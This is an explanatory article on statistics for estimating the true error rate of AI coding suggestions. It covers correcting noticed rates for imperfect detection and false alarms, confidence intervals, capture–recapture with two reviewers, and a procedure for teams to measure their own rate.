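A trusting developer might have a tool that is wrong 20% of the time. If she catches half the faulty suggestions and never objects to a sound one, she reports 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all suggestions as wrong. A suspicious developer might have a better tool, wrong only 10% of the time. If she catches 90% of the faulty suggestions but also objects to 10% of the sound ones, she reports 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

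These inputs are hypothetical, but they show that a developer's own estimate can be too low or too high even when the developer remembers accurately. Anyone who chose between the tools by comparing the two reports would also pick the wrong one.

The noticed rate equals the true rate when misses and false alarms are equal in number. A developer who misses 8 of 20 faulty suggestions and rejects 8 of 80 sound ones reports the correct error rate, 20%, despite misjudging 16 suggestions. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked recommended titles against a catalog and made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly canceled out, its overall rate was only 4 percentage points off.

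As with AI reviewers, false alarms can outnumber real findings when most code is sound. If 1% of suggestions are faulty, and a developer catches half of those but also rejects 3% of the sound ones, she reports about 3.5% of suggestions as faulty.

### Working backwards

Solving the equation for *e* gives

*e* = (*n* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers.

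The table shows the true error rate for a developer who notices faults in 10% of suggestions, the figure one Hacker News commenter gave for ChatGPT.

| Detection rate | No false alarms | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| 25% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The same 10% is therefore compatible with true rates from 6% to 40%, and the commenter had no way of knowing which cell applied.

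Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the calculation also fails completely if *d* and *f* are equal, because it then divides by zero. A developer who objects to faulty and sound code equally often would report the same rate however often the tool was wrong.

If *d* and *f* are close but not equal, small errors in *n* become large errors in *e*. Kaufman and Murali's programmers caught 49% of incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of correct ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. At those rates, each extra point in the noticed rate adds 1 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3 points to the calculated error rate.

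Those programmers would have judged 26% of the assertions wrong if none were and 49% if all were, so any mixture would give a noticed rate between the two. Entering a noticed rate of 10% into the calculation gives a negative error rate, which is impossible. Someone who reports 10% at work must therefore reject sound suggestions less often than those programmers rejected correct assertions.

A negative result usually means that *d* or *f* came from too little data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero because the correction relied on three labeled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but the estimates are still uncertain.

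No correction helps if the reviewer notices no errors, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23.

Even plausible results can be very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's mistakes lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because researchers had measured it on only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. A team that measured its reviewers' false alarms on 30 correct suggestions would have the same problem.

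The detection rate must also fit the work being measured, so a team can't safely borrow one from a published experiment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs from open-source projects and two large company code bases. Detection was up to 25.5% worse on the company code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project.

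### What review leaves behind

The noticed rate describes the suggestions a developer rejects, but the ones she accepts affect her project. If 20 of 100 suggestions are faulty, the trusting developer notices 10 of the faulty ones, rejects them, and accepts the other 90 suggestions. Ten of those 90 are faulty, so her review has cut the error rate from 20% to about 11%.

In general, the share of accepted suggestions that are faulty is

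*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *n*).

For the suspicious developer, the share of accepted suggestions that are faulty is 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%. She complains about AI errors nearly twice as often as her trusting colleague, but a much smaller share of the suggestions she accepts are faulty. Her better tool explains only part of this difference, since with her colleague's tool her share would rise only to 2.7%. However, her suspicion also leads her to reject nine sound suggestions out of every hundred her tool makes, or eight with her colleague's tool.

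The formula assumes that developers discard every suggestion they object to. If the trusting developer repairs the 10 faulty ones instead, she keeps all 100 suggestions, 10% of which were faulty before her repairs.

### From suggestions to sessions

A developer may think in sessions instead of single suggestions. If 5% of suggestions are faulty and errors are independent, the chance that a session of 20 suggestions contains at least one is

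1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

"It's wrong 5% of the time" and "it gets something wrong most times I use it" can therefore describe the same tool.

If a developer sees 20 suggestions per session and finds an error in one session out of five, the tool's error rate per suggestion is 1 − 0.8^(1/20), or about 1.1%. Someone who answered Qodo's question with sessions in mind could have said "one in five" about a tool that is wrong about once in 90 suggestions.

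Errors in real sessions tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands the task will probably get several suggestions wrong. If faulty suggestions always came in groups of four, the same 5% error rate would affect at most 25% of sessions. Converting a per-session rate into a per-suggestion rate therefore requires knowing roughly how errors cluster.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also requires *n*, *d* and *f* to refer to the same kind of item. *Catching One in Five* applies a detection rate for types of defect to single turns of a conversation, and warns that the result is only an order-of-magnitude illustration. A team would make the same mistake if it measured how many faulty pull requests its reviewers catch and used that rate to correct a count of faulty suggestions.

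### How much chance matters

A developer who judges every suggestion perfectly can still see an unrepresentative sample. If the true error rate is 20% and she examines 50 suggestions, the usual approximation puts the range she will see about 95% of the time at

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.11,

or about 9% to 31%. In whole suggestions, that is between 5 and 15 faulty ones. With 500 suggestions, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%.

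The trusting developer, who notices only half the faults, would usually notice between one and nine faults in 50 suggestions. Two people with the same tool and habits could therefore report error rates of 4% and 16% without unusual luck.

The approximation works poorly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, partly because the results are often correlated. A developer learns less about the error rate from fifty suggestions in three sessions than from fifty suggestions in fifty sessions.

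It can also produce impossible numbers. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs in their collection by hand and judged 37 of them (92.5%) valid. The usual formula gives an upper limit of 100.7%. They used the Wilson interval instead, which never goes below 0% or above 100%. For *k* faulty items out of *N*, its 95% limits are

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*N* − *k*)/*N* + 0.96)) / (*N* + 3.84).

For 37 out of 40, this gives an interval of 80.1% to 97.4%. A developer who counts 10 faulty suggestions out of 50 would report an error rate of 11% to 33%. If she finds none in 50, the interval is 0% to 7%, while the usual formula would give exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

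### Estimating unseen bugs from two reviewers

None of this helps a team that doesn't know its detection rate. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch. They use a method called capture–recapture, in which they catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Two reviewers can do the same with bugs if they check the same code separately. Say that Ana finds 12 bugs, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ana found 6 of Ben's 10 bugs, which suggests that she finds about 60% of all bugs. If her 12 are 60% of the total, there are 20:

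12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different bugs, so they probably missed about 4. If the two lists contain faulty suggestions from a sample of 100, the estimated error rate is 20%.

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the method to software inspections in the early 1990s. They didn't know the true number of defects in their documents, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they couldn't have known about defects that everyone missed.

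The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all bugs are equally easy to find. Bugs that are hard for everyone break the second assumption. With 20 easy and 20 hard bugs, and the detection rates of 90% and 10% from the earlier example, each reviewer finds 20 bugs. Both reviewers find about 16.4 of the same bugs, almost all of them easy. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24 bugs instead of 40. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed about one bug when they had missed 16.

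In theory, the reviewers could estimate the numbers of easy and hard bugs separately, which gives the right total here. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam improved their estimates with a similar filtering method in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. But with two reviewers, the expected number of hard bugs that both find is only 0.2, so they would usually have none in common and the estimate would require dividing by zero.

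Other problems push the estimate up. If Ana looks only for security faults and Ben only for wrong calculations, they will have few bugs in common even if they find nearly everything between them. False alarms also raise the estimate, since two people rarely report the same one. If Ana and Ben each had three false alarms on their lists, the estimate would rise from 20 to 15 × 13 / 6 ≈ 33.

### How accurate the method is

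*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on NASA software professionals' inspections of eight documents that described what software should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects. For each one, the researchers formed every possible pair of inspectors and compared the resulting estimates with the true total.

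With two inspectors, the median estimate from the formula above was 45% too low. If Ana and Ben's estimate were off by that much, the code would contain about 36 bugs and they would have missed 20 instead of the estimated 4. Multiplying the estimates by a fixed correction factor didn't fix the problem, because the size of the error varied too much between documents. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and a formula that allows for bugs of different difficulty.

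El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects each. They preferred a variant by the statistician Chapman, which still gives an answer when the two lists have nothing in common:

(12 + 1)(10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19.4.

For two inspectors of equal, average ability, the median estimate from this variant was 3% too low when all the defects were easy to find, 33% too low when a third were very hard to find, and 57% too low when two thirds were. The formula is therefore least accurate when many of the bugs are subtle, and those are the bugs a team would most like to count.

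The estimates were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. In most of the simulated conditions, they led to better decisions than the common practice of never reinspecting. A team that gets a high estimate should probably inspect again, but a low estimate is not much reassurance. The method never became common. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most researchers had evaluated it and that more practical experience was needed.

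AI reviewers make it easy to get a second list of bugs, but two AI reviewers are a poor pair because they tend to find the same ones. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 projects for 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. When one model found a bug in all nine of its runs, other models found it 87% of the time, compared with only 5% when the first model never found it. The best setup found just 20.8% of the bugs, so two agents can find many of the same bugs and still miss many others.

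A person and an AI model may be a better pair. Yang and colleagues' open-source collection has 1,000 bugs, half of which human reviewers caught before the code was merged. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the ones the human reviewers had missed. That makes 500 bugs for the people, 719 for the AI and 398 in common, so capture–recapture would give

500 × 719 / 398 ≈ 903.

This estimate is only 10% too low. But the people and the AI together found 821 bugs, so the formula implies that they missed 82, when they actually missed 179. The collection also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so counting the rest would probably make the estimate look worse.

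### How a team can measure its own rate

A team that wants its own error rate needs a sample of suggestions and a way to measure how many faults its reviewers miss.

1. **Fix the unit and the definition.** The item could be the code in one chat answer, exactly as the tool first showed it. A fault could be a wrong result for any input the request covers. Borderline cases need a written rule, since even careful checkers disagree. When Paina and colleagues had a person and an AI agent check the same 100 bugs in their collection, the person rejected 12 and the agent 17, but only 6 were the same.
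2. **Sample at random.** The team should draw from a log of everything the tool suggested, including what developers rejected, and spread the sample over many people and sessions. Asking colleagues for examples would mostly produce the memorable failures.
3. **Check deeply.** Two people should examine each suggestion separately, run it on unusual inputs and ask what the request really required. Neither should see the other's verdict, or an AI tool's, before giving their own. If the team confirms each reported fault with a failing test, and someone checks that the test is right, false alarms should nearly disappear.
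4. **Seed known bugs.** The team mixes in extra suggestions with bugs it already knows about, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. The share they find is an estimate of *d*. Mills proposed seeding in 1972, but later researchers argued that artificial bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. Real bugs from the project's own history are a better choice.
5. **Report an interval.** The team divides the confirmed error rate by *d* and gives a range with the result, along with the unit and the definition.

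For example, a team checks 200 suggestions and confirms faults in 24 of them, or 12%. Its reviewers also find 30 of 40 seeded bugs, so *d* is 75% and the estimated error rate is 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%. With no false alarms, the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues' article gives a standard error of

(1 / *d*) × √(*n*(1 − *n*)/200 + *e*²·*d*(1 − *d*)/40) ≈ 0.034,

so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23%. It allows for chance in both samples but not for seeded bugs that were too easy. If the reviewers catch only half of the natural bugs, the true rate is 24%, just outside the interval.
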